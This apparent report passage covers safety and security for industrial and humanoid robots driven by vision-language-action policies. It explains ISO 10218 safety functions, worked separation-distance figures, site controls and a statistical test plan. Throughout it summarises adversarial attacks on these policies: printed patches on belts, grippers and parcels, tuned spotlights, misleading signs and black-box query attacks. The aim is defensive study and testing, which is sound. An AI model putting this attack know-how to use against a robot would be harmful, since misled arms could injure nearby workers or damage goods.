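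## Limiting harm when the policy is misled

Safety functions limit where the robot's arm can go, how fast it moves and how hard it pushes, or stop it when someone comes too close. They do this whatever the policy outputs, but they don't improve the robot's decisions.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. At the depot, a switch on the fence gate detects when someone opens it, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and two heavy switches called contactors cut power to the motors. This chain doesn't use the policy's cameras or computer. A misled VLA can keep outputting actions, but the motors have no power to carry them out.

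### What the standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the parcels and the fence (ISO, 2025). Part 2 has absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that this specification will become a standard in its own right. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be validated as collaborative. A supplier's claim that an arm is collaborative therefore doesn't establish that it is safe with a particular gripper at a particular bench.

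European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), so a deployer should check which edition a supplier used. The legal force of these standards is a separate matter.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. Several of the functions it lists can limit harm when a policy is misled. Speed monitoring checks that the arm stays below a set speed. Workspace limits keep the arm inside a set region, either through software or through mechanical stops that block a joint from turning further. After a stop, a restart interlock prevents the arm from moving again until someone resets it.

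A driverless taxi incident in San Francisco shows why the interlock matters. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the taxi dragged a pedestrian along a street after its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying put.

Safety functions can fail too. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades their reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1 requires level d for most robots and level b for Class I robots, which weigh at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Level d allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 also required redundant hardware. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee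 member explains that the new edition drops this requirement for functions with no more than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 258 years of continuous running.

These rates describe how often equipment fails by itself. They don't apply to an attacker who can cause the same failure at will.

### Cybersecurity in the 2025 revision

The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new clause in Part 1 covers a cyber-threat assessment, secure communication interfaces, user authentication, and encryption where the assessment finds a risk. The manufacturer's handbook must also describe the measures against unauthorised access. ISO covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". ELE Times reports that ISO's robot safety committee is preparing further guidance, ISO 20218-3.

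An intruder who raised the arm's speed limit or shrank the scanner's field could make every distance calculation wrong. The checksums that the 2025 edition introduces for safety settings can reveal such a change, which helps protect the safety functions themselves.

None of these measures prevents someone from sticking a pattern on the belt frame. Part 2 covers specified misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. It is debatable whether that includes a computed patch, but an integrator who has read the attack research would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable. The deployer should ask for the risk assessment to cover a misled policy, whatever the cause.

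### The separation distance, worked through

Suppose the depot removes one side of the fence so that staff can wheel out full bins, and installs a safety-rated laser scanner there. The scanner has to stop the arm before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out:

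S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*Sh* is how far the person walks before the arm has stopped. *Sr* is how far the arm moves while the system reacts, and *Ss* is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand that reaches past the point of detection, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. ISO 10218-2 now includes how to calculate this distance in a mandatory annex.

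In this illustration, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (Sh) | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's movement during the reaction (Sr) | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm's braking distance (Ss) | Assumed | 0.15 m |
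| Reach and measurement errors (C + Zd + Zr) | Assumed | 0.30 m |
| **Total** | | **1.19 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, sets a speed of 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. Its 2024 edition has a revised formula, according to Drives and Controls, but ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition.

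The arm can start slowing before someone reaches the 1.19-metre stopping line. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner that slows the arm steadily as a person crosses an outer warning field and stops it when they enter an inner protective field. If the warning field began at 2.19 metres, the arm would run at half speed with a person 1.69 metres away.

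A patch aimed at the policy's camera does not change any number in the table. The scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its laser beam and has no image-recognition model for the patch to mislead. The brakes work the same way whether the policy is moving the arm towards the right bin or the wrong one.

This holds only if the arm can't exceed the speed in the calculation. If a misled policy drives the arm at 2 metres per second, it needs 0.6 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop with the same braking force, and the required distance rises to 2.22 metres. A scanner set for 1.19 metres would trigger too late. The speed limit therefore has to be a safety function too, not a setting in the policy's software.

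It is also safer to calculate the distance as if the arm were always heading for the person at its maximum permitted speed, with the heaviest load it can pick up. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* describes systems that instead recalculate the distance continuously from how fast the robot is currently moving towards the person. A patch can turn the arm sharply in a single step, so an arm that is moving away from someone could turn towards them just after such a system has calculated a short distance.

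### When a patch can defeat the safeguard

A patch can affect safety if a learned vision model also serves as the safety sensor. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system in which deep-learning models locate people in the workspace, and the robot runs as fast as their distance allows. A patch would not change the required distance of 1.19 metres, but it could make the system overestimate the actual distance. If a patterned shirt kept the model from detecting a person, the arm would continue at full speed as they approached. The 0.3 metres of allowances cover a hand's reach and small measurement errors, but not a failure to detect someone.

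A separate safety camera helps only if the same pattern doesn't mislead both models. Even without an attack, learned person detection has difficulty matching the reliability of conventional safety equipment. If 20 people an hour approach the arm and the model misses one in a thousand, it makes a dangerous error every 50 hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is rough, because performance levels mainly concern equipment faults rather than recognition errors, but the model's error rate is 20,000 times that limit.

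The stop signal can also depend on a computer it should be independent of, so using a laser sensor is not enough to make a stop a safety function. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid a laser-based obstacle stop that ran on board the robot, but they left it out of their safety case because they had not established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the robot.

Muting, the temporary suspension of a protective sensor, is another possible weakness. For example, a light curtain triggers a stop when something breaks its beams, but it can be muted to let a parcel through. If a learned model classifies the approaching objects, a pattern on a person's clothing might cause the system to mistake them for a parcel and mute the curtain. Deployers should ask integrators to trace each stop from sensor to motor, including anything that can suspend it, and should not count on any stop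 that relies on the policy's camera or computer.

### Harms that these safeguards miss

A safety scanner can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong parcel. The movement may be slow, gentle and inside the permitted workspace. At the depot, this mistake delays a delivery, but in a pharmacy it could give a patient the wrong medicine. A separate barcode check after the pick would catch many of these errors without relying on the policy.

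A dropped load can travel beyond the arm's workspace. If the gripper opens 1.5 metres above the floor while moving sideways at 2 metres per second, the parcel lands about 1.1 metres from the release point. A fence with a solid lower section would stop it, unlike an open side with a scanner. BSI's edition of ISO 10218-2 links falling and ejected objects to the general requirements for grippers and other tools. A gripper that holds its load when the power fails still opens if the policy commands it to. The integrator can add an interlock that allows the gripper to open only when the joint readings show that it is above a bin.

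Force limits offer little protection from sharp tools. At 50 newtons, a blunt surface of one square centimetre exerts a pressure of 0.5 megapascals, while a blade touching one square millimetre exerts 50 megapascals. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* therefore adds limits on speed and torque, and keeps the arm within a region above the cutting board. A misled policy could still cut badly, or cut a hand that entered the region. Force limits also offer little protection from hot objects. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues to show that what a robot carries can make a harmless-looking task dangerous.

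Goods have even less protection than people. A force that a person's forearm can tolerate may crush a carton of eggs, and an emergency stop can shake a load loose. The deployer can set a lower grip force for fragile items, but if the policy identifies those items from camera images, an adversarial patch may change that classification too.

Safeguards also give an attacker a way to interrupt work. Anyone who repeatedly steps into the scanner's field can keep the arm stopped, and so can a patch that drives the arm against a workspace limit. A stoppage is much better than a collision, but it still costs the depot money.

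### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power makes a conventional arm safe because its brakes hold it in place, but a walking robot may fall over. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap" because existing safety methods assume that a machine without power is harmless, while a two-legged robot needs power and working software to stand still.

One study examined safety stops with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command over a wireless link. The researchers could assess the equipment as far as the controller by ordinary methods. In a Siemens reference design for a conventional machine, the complete stop chain has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no equivalent figure because its stop chain ends in the manufacturer's balancing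 software, whose failure rate nobody has established.

Stopping was also slow. The robot itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, depending partly on its stride, since a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can itself cause a fall. The team puts the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds, including a measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. But the system is set to tolerate a delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, compared with 0.64 metres in the arm example. The deployer would have to add the robot's own movement towards the person and the space it could fall into.

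When the team deliberately broke the communication link in 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced stop every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true rate of falls during such stops could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound used for the robot-arm experiments.

A patch in front of the cameras won't directly affect a balance controller that uses only joint and motion sensors, but it could still make the policy swing a heavy load at a bad moment or walk the robot towards the edge of its cell. The forces may be large. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

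No finished ISO standard covers these robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes mobility hazards when an arm is on a mobile platform, and ISO's draft for industrial mobile robots excludes those that balance actively. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by mid-2026, so the committee was reviewing it and the requirements could still change. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026.

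ISO 25785-1 will cover only the robot, and a second part is planned for its integration into a workplace. It will also apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it won't cover a humanoid serving customers in a shop. A deployer who buys a humanoid now should ask for its longest measured stopping time and distance, in mid-stride and with a full load, and keep people out of the area where it could walk or fall before it comes to rest.

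## Securing the site

Safety functions limit what a misled arm can do, but the sticker stays on the belt frame and can keep spoiling picks. Keeping it out of view is the deployer's job. Physical attacks depend on visibility, placement and viewpoint, which a deployer can influence. Most of the model-level security defences that Gong and colleagues review harden the model itself, and there appears to be no published trial of site controls against an attack on a working robot. The attack experiments provide evidence about which surfaces and lamps matter. Some other measures come from established security practice, and the rest are inferences.

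### Mapping the sight lines

The deployer can start mapping the surfaces each camera sees from the frames saved for the threat model, but these may miss a window whose blind was down or a screen that was off. A more thorough method is for one person to carry a brightly coloured card around the room while another watches the live video and marks every surface where the card appears. The arm should move through its full range during this check, because the wrist camera moves with it. Each camera needs its own map because, as *Beyond the Patch* argues, a flat print that misleads the fixed camera may have little effect on the wrist camera.

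The map should include whatever is visible through the windows. Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who owns a rooftop in a drone's view and can put any message on it, and a neighbour could do the same with a wall opposite the loading door. The map should also include screens, routes where people walk in patterned clothes, places where goods arrive, and loose objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack that uses a ball wrapped in a computed pattern and placed in the robot's workspace.

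Experiments help somewhat in ranking these surfaces. In simulations of white-box attacks on OpenVLA, *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports modest effects from patches that filled up to 1% of the picture. At 2% the robot failed in 77% of runs, and at 5% in 99%. If the depot's overhead picture covers a square metre, a patch filling 2% of it is about 14 centimetres across. For a wrist camera that sees a 20-centimetre-wide area of the belt, the patch is under 3 centimetres across.

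Position also matters, because Liu and colleagues' patch did more harm under the object the robot had to move than elsewhere on the table, on all five policies they tested. The stretch of belt where parcels stop therefore ranks first. Walls still belong on the map, because in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* a printed patch on a wall made an arm pick up the wrong object.

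The next step is to reduce what the map covers. A plain board can hide the visitors' walkway, and tilting the camera slightly may take a window out of view. This advice is an inference. A policy can also perform worse when its camera moves, so the integrator should finalize the camera's view before recording the training data.

### Dividing the site into zones

A deployer can borrow the method of zones and conduits from IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* defines a zone as a group of systems that share security requirements because of how they are related functionally, logically and physically, and a conduit as a group of communication channels between zones. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains that every asset has to be in a zone.

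A network diagram drawn this way would show the cable from the depot's overhead camera but not the light that enters its lens. Treating each line of sight as a conduit extends the standard, which does not require it. At the depot, this would create an inner zone containing the belt, gripper, cameras and lamps. Only named people could enter it, and only approved print could appear there. An outer zone would contain everything else the cameras can see. Staff and escorted visitors could enter it, but its surfaces would be plain and nobody could put up a poster without permission. People who work near the belt would wear plain overalls.

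Controlling who enters is ordinary security practice. *Search and screening*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends that staff wear passes at all times and that security staff challenge anyone without one. It also tells organisations to ask what their access policy is for contractors. Passes don't stop the depot's highest-ranked attacker, the cleaner, who has one. The deployer has to check the scene after people with permitted access leave.

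### Signs, labels and printed surfaces

The simplest measure is to keep a register of every sign, label and poster in a camera's view. Each entry has a photograph of the item, its position and the name of the person who approved it. Staff report anything that isn't on the register, even if it looks harmless.

There is good evidence against relying on guards to spot what looks suspicious. A guard looking for strange patterns would miss the natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Burbano and colleagues' signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a guard may not be able to read them.

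The deployer's own notices need attention if the robot uses a vision-language planner, because a genuine safety notice can look much like the notes claiming authority in Samarakoon and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that such notices should face the people approaching the robot and not its camera, as long as everyone who needs to read them still can.

### Goods from unknown senders

ProtectUK, the British police's counter-terrorism advice service, suggests processing all deliveries in one place, ideally off-site or in an area that staff can easily isolate, and recommends that post-room staff briefly inspect each item. PAS 97, a British specification for mail screening, focuses on letters and small parcels from any outside source, whether sent by post, hand or courier, according to NPSA's *Introduction to PAS 97:2021*.

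This is established practice, but for a different danger. A screener looking for explosives or powders will pass a cardboard box with a busy print on it, so the deployer has to add an instruction, such as that any box with a large pattern, or with writing beyond the address and handling labels, be sorted by hand.

Covering the goods would be more reliable, but whether it is practical depends on the volume. A factory that receives 40 crates a day can tip the parts into its own plain bins. At the depot, spending ten seconds wrapping each of 8,000 parcels would take 22 hours of labour a day, leaving the arm of little use. Setting aside only the 2% with the most print would mean sorting 160 parcels a day by hand. If the robot has to read the packaging, as in a pharmacy, it can't do its job with the packaging covered. The policy also needs training on whatever cover the deployer chooses.

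Contracts with packaging suppliers can require them to give notice before changing a tape or carton. The integrator can then test a few samples before thousands arrive.

### Comparing the scene at each shift

Once the installation has passed its tests, someone parks the arm in a fixed position, clears the belt and saves a picture from every camera. At the start of each shift, and after any cleaning or maintenance, the arm returns to that position and the software compares new pictures with the saved ones. A person checks any differences before work begins.

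The comparison should subtract one picture from the other in small blocks. Suppose a 14-centimetre sticker, which covers 2% of the depot's picture, changes the brightness beneath it by 50 levels out of 255. The average over the whole picture changes by only one level, which an ageing lamp could also cause. With blocks 5 centimetres wide, the sticker completely covers at least one block wherever it lies, and that block changes by the full 50 levels. Subtraction also avoids using a second learned model, which the same pattern might mislead.

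Nobody has tested this check on a robot under attack, but it takes only a few minutes per shift, and finding the sticker after one shift instead of ten would cut the loss by about 90%. The check also catches dirty lenses and knocked cameras, but it misses anything that arrives later, such as a patterned parcel. It gradually becomes worthless if staff approve a new reference picture whenever the alarm annoys them, so only one named person should be able to change the picture.

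### The gripper, the cameras and the lamps

A small sticker on the gripper can cover much of the wrist camera's image, so the gripper needs its own reference photograph, taken against a plain card. Locked camera mounts and tamper-evident seals on the housings are ordinary security practice.

Experiments support protecting the lighting. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, added one spotlight to simulated scenes and searched for its most harmful colour, brightness, height and beam width. The search used only the robot's behaviour, without access to the model. SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 58% to 89% of runs without the spotlight, depending on the group of tasks, and in none with the optimised spotlight. Spotlights with random settings cut its success rate to between 8% and 22%. In one run the arm strayed 115.5 centimetres from its normal path.

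The earlier threat model gave low priority to someone shining a light through the door, because the disturbance would be brief. That still seems right for a passer-by, but these results are a reason to worry about a lamp that a contractor changes or tilts, because it may stay that way for months. In the physical version of the experiment, the spotlight stood outside the cameras' view, so a map of the surfaces they can see would not include it. The deployer should lock the dimmers, record the type and angle of each lamp, and shade the belt from the loading door.

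Training with varied lighting, which an integrator may cite as a defence, can teach a policy to ignore colour. Watanabe and colleagues found that training with strongly altered colours protected a simulated robot but had this side effect. When a real arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball, it succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials with that training, compared with 78.8% without it. When they varied everything except hue during training, the arm succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Any demonstration of robustness to lighting should therefore include a task that depends on colour.

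### The model's version and its outputs

The exact name and version of the starting model should not appear on the robot's nameplate, in press releases or in job adverts. This follows the usual need-to-know practice, but it gives limited protection because anyone who guesses the model correctly can begin the kind of transfer attack that Wang, Xu and Li describe.

Better evidence supports restricting access to the action outputs. The black-box attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* made the robot fail in 49% of runs with 12,800 queries to the policy, and in every run with 204,800. At a quarter of a second each, 204,800 queries take about 14 hours, so an attacker could run them all on a test computer left unattended over a weekend.

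Limiting the rate of queries would not stop this attack, because a working robot also queries its policy several times a second. A better defence is an interface that requires a login, keeps a log and accepts pictures only from the robot's own cameras. The attacker would then have to hold each candidate pattern in front of a camera. The same rules should apply to demonstration units and spare computers that run the same policy.

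Robots fall under operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners write in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025) that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. They also warn that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. The depot's reference pictures are such data because they reveal the camera angles and lighting, so they need the same protection as the model.

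### Four kinds of site

The ratings in this table are inferences from who can reach what, not measurements.

| Control | Fenced factory cell | Shared warehouse | Hospital corridor | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight-line map | Valid for months | Changes as pallets move | Possible for a fixed route | Out of date within hours |
| Limits on entry | Strong | Moderate, with drivers and agency staff | Weak, with patients and visitors | Residents and guests decide |
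| Control of signs and prints | Strong | Moderate | Weak, because people need the signs | None |
| Covering goods | Often practical | Practical at low volumes | Practical for the robot's own load | Rarely practical |
| Scene comparison | Every shift | At fixed work stations | At the charging dock | Not practical |
| Fixed lighting | Strong | Moderate | Weak, with windows and night dimming | None |

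The parcel depot is fenced like a factory cell but handles goods from strangers, so it is strong in every row of the table except the one about covering goods.

Hospitals already use such robots widely. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for authorising robots site by site, cites Diligent Robotics' report of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. The American Hospital Association (2025) suggests that hospitals use the agencies' guidance for physical plant such as energy control and life-safety systems, and covering the robots in the corridors would be a small extension. Lighting could be a particular problem there. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025), random changes in the brightness of indoor lights made navigation models fail in 12% to 75% of attacks, depending on the test. A hospital can't control what visitors wear or keep the lights constant all night, but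 it can fix the robot's route, lock its load compartment and have staff at both ends.

Most of these controls don't work in a home. Residents choose the wallpaper, leave the television on and bring in parcels, and they won't keep a register of every object that enters. Eide and Holt propose that evidence from a factory or an institution should not count towards authorising the same robot in a private household. That seems right for attacks through the surroundings, because good results in a factory cell may depend heavily on controls that the home lacks. A household robot has to rely on the defences in its model and on limits to its speed, force and tasks.

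### Responding to a suspected attack

Staff should suspect an attack when failures suddenly cluster around one place or one kind of parcel, when they find a print that isn't on the register, or when the arm freezes for no apparent reason. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a printed patch made a real arm stop, and the arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch. An innocent cause is more likely in most cases, but the first steps are the same.

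1. Stop the robot with its protective stop or emergency stop, not with a command to the model. Eide and Holt's sequence for any exception is to secure held objects, announce the robot's status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If the scene itself is suspect, the policy should not control the withdrawal.

2. Keep people out of the arm's reach and away from anything it could drop. Nobody should touch an unfamiliar object until someone has ruled out that it is dangerous in itself. If that is in doubt, the deployer should call the police.

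3. Preserve the evidence before anyone cleans. Burbano and colleagues' attacker removes the sign afterwards, so the video may be all that remains. Staff should save the pictures exactly as the policy received them, along with the instructions, actions, joint readings and software version, before the system overwrites them. They should photograph the object where it is, note which lamps were on, then bag it and record who has it. For suspicious deliveries, ProtectUK advises that witnesses write down what they saw immediately and don't discuss it before the police arrive. The same routine suits a suspected patch.

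4. Reset the policy's state, because the damage can continue after the patch has gone. Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary saved state of their simulator left out the gripper's current command and the last camera picture, and that a missing gripper command alone changed the robot's next action. By inference, a real reset should clear queued actions, stored pictures, any list of remembered objects and a planner's earlier messages. The arm should then return to its starting position along a programmed path.

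5. Restart from a known scene. Staff remove unfinished parcels, compare the cameras' pictures with the approved ones and run a few familiar parcels at low speed with nobody inside the fence. A named person makes the decision to resume. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, so the robot's own report that all is well should not settle it.

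The agencies also recommend written procedures for incidents and warn that staff can lose the skills to work without the AI. For the depot, that means keeping a few people in practice at sorting parcels by hand. Otherwise staff will be under pressure to peel off the sticker, wipe the belt and switch the arm back on before anyone has saved the video. Some incidents must also be reported by law, which is another reason to keep the evidence.

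## Testing and auditing the installed robot

The earlier estimate for the belt-frame sticker relied on a guess about what share of a laboratory effect would remain at the depot. Testing the depot's own arm can replace that guess with a measurement and show whether the site's defences work. The procedure below combines established methods from robot evaluation and security testing, but there appears to be no published trial of the whole procedure on a working robot.

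### Agreeing on the claim

The assessor and the deployer first write down what the test should establish. For the depot, a testable claim might be that the arm makes an unsafe movement in fewer than 1% of picks when one printed pattern, up to 15 centimetres wide, is on the belt frame, the gripper or a parcel. A claim such as "the robot resists adversarial patches" is too vague to test.

They also record the gripper, the tasks, the wording of the instructions, and the position and settings of every camera. The model tested must be the exact version that runs on the robot. Integrators often compress a model to fit a small computer by storing its parameters less precisely. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's guide to attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that compression can add weaknesses to those of the original model. A test of the uncompressed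 model on a laboratory server could miss these added weaknesses. The robot should also act at its normal rate during the test because, as *Physical AI* points out, changing the rate changes the system under test.

The assessor scores each pick in three ways:

- **Unsafe movement.** The arm leaves its permitted region, exceeds a set speed or force, or releases a load where it could hit someone.
- **Wrong action.** The arm picks up the wrong parcel or puts it in the wrong bin.
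- **Task failure.** The parcel doesn't reach the right bin within the time limit, for whatever reason.

Instruments that don't depend on the policy's cameras should measure the arm's speed, force and position. The safety functions stay on, and nobody stands within the arm's reach. If a safety function has to stop the arm, the pick still counts as an unsafe movement by the policy.

The pass marks also need to be set before testing. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for deciding whether a policy is ready for deployment, sets five limits, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. A policy that misses any of the five fails. The collision limit means little unless the number of trials is also specified, because almost any robot can avoid collisions in a short test.

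### Running the test

1. **Commission the patches.** A laboratory with experience of physical attacks computes them, using whatever access to the model the threat model gives the attacker. It numbers every print, keeps the image files, and collects and destroys the prints afterwards. Recordings of the attack trials may contain usable copies of the patterns, so they need the same protection.

2. **Check that the patches work on something.** The laboratory first shows that they mislead an undefended copy of the model. Without this check, a good result could mean only that the patches were bad.

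3. **Prepare matched starts.** The assessor draws up a random list of parcels, starting positions and lighting conditions, and uses the same list for every condition.

4. **Run four conditions in mixed order.** The first is the clean scene. The second adds ordinary clutter, such as a new poster or a different packing tape. The third has a random patch and the fourth an attack patch, with the same size, position, paper and printer for both.

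5. **Attack each camera alone, then all of them together.** A sticker on the gripper can affect only the wrist camera, and one at the far end of the belt frame only the overhead camera. The random patches go in the same places.

6. **Repeat with redesigned patches.** The laboratory receives the defended model and computes new patches against it, because fixed patches can make a defence look much better than it is.

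Mixing the order of the trials keeps a change in lighting from being mistaken for the effect of a patch. The people who reset the scene and score the picks shouldn't know whether a pattern is random or computed. This is feasible because both can look like coloured noise.

In Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes, patches computed without simulated changes of view had almost no effect once the view changed. Simulating changes in angle, position and size helped far more than simulating blur or camera noise. Because the quality of the patches matters so much, the laboratory should state which changes it simulated and how much computing it used. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues gave their redesigned patch attack the same 50,000 steps as the old one, which is a sensible minimum.

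Their simulations also show why the assessor can't predict the effect of attacking both cameras from tests of each camera alone. On the shorter tasks, the undefended robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs with no patch, 88.8% with a patch in the external camera's picture and 61.4% with one in the wrist camera's picture. With both patches, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, compared with the about 56% expected if the patches had reduced success independently.

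The test needs redesigned patches because defences have a poor record against them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that got past 13 defences. They also describe simpler attacks. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than computed patterns. An assessor should therefore also spend an hour or two on crude interference, such as tape over part of a lens.

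### How many trials

If *n* independent trials produce no unsafe movements, the upper bound on their rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, as it was earlier for attacks that never succeeded. The last column applies that bound to the depot's 8,000 picks a day.

| Trials with no unsafe movement | Upper bound on the rate | Unsafe movements a day still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 1,110 |
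| 50 | 5.8% | About 465 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 236 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 80 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 8 |

Three hundred trials without an unsafe movement are a reasonable minimum for accepting the depot's claim, but they can't show that the policy is safe around people. They can't rule out a rate of 80 unsafe movements a day for as long as a patch is in view. The safety functions therefore have to protect people, and the patch test mainly shows how often those functions would have to act.

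One unsafe movement in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To allow for one such event and keep the bound at 1%, the assessor would have to plan 473 trials from the start. Adding 173 trials only after seeing the event would make the test invalid, because it would give a robot that should fail a second chance to pass. Assessors who want the option to stop early or add trials need a sequential test, which is designed for checking the results repeatedly.

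Task failures are common enough to estimate with fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error for a success rate near 50% at about 30 percentage points with 10 trials and about 10 points with 100. Comparing two conditions takes more trials. With 300 picks in each condition, the assessor has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% with the random patch to 18% with the attack patch. Distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per condition, according to *Physical AI*. Matched starts can reduce these numbers.

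A graded score, such as how far the robot got through the task, can reduce the number of trials much further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with a graded score. This helps when testing task performance, but the claim about unsafe movements still needs 300 trials because it depends on counting events.

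The arithmetic depends on the trials being independent, which 300 picks in one afternoon are not. They share the light, the arm's temperature and the exact position of the sticker. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which each job starts from whatever state the last one left, recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs. A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

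effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of picks per run and ρ is the correlation between picks in the same run. If the assessor makes 300 picks in 10 runs of 30 and ρ is 0.1, the picks provide about as much information as 77 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.8%. If no unsafe movement occurs, the assessor cannot estimate ρ from the results, so it is safer to reset everything between picks, using a new parcel, a new sticker position and the next lighting condition on the list.

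The number of different patches also matters, because 300 picks beside one patch support a claim about only that patch. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. Even 300 different patches would support a claim only about patches like those the laboratory makes, and an attacker could make a more effective one.

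For the depot, the full plan looks like this:

| Condition | Cameras | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scene | None attacked | 300 |
| Ordinary clutter | Any | 300 |
| Random patch | Overhead, wrist, both | 900 |
| Attack patch | Overhead, wrist, both | 900 |
| Attack patch redesigned against the defence | Overhead, wrist, both | 900 |
| **Total** | | **3,300** |

At two minutes per trial, including the reset, this takes 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A deployer who can't spare the arm for that long should test fewer conditions and make a narrower claim. Cutting every condition to 30 trials instead would leave each upper bound near 10%.

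### When a simulation can replace physical trials

AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang's software for placing a patch in a reconstructed scene, is the closest thing to a ready-made tool for finding where a patch works. To test it, Yuan and Zhang put printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. They then rendered the same views and compared how often the patch fooled an image classifier in the photographs and in the renderings. The last column shows results for the usual shortcut, which pastes a transformed patch onto the picture.

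| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All views | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

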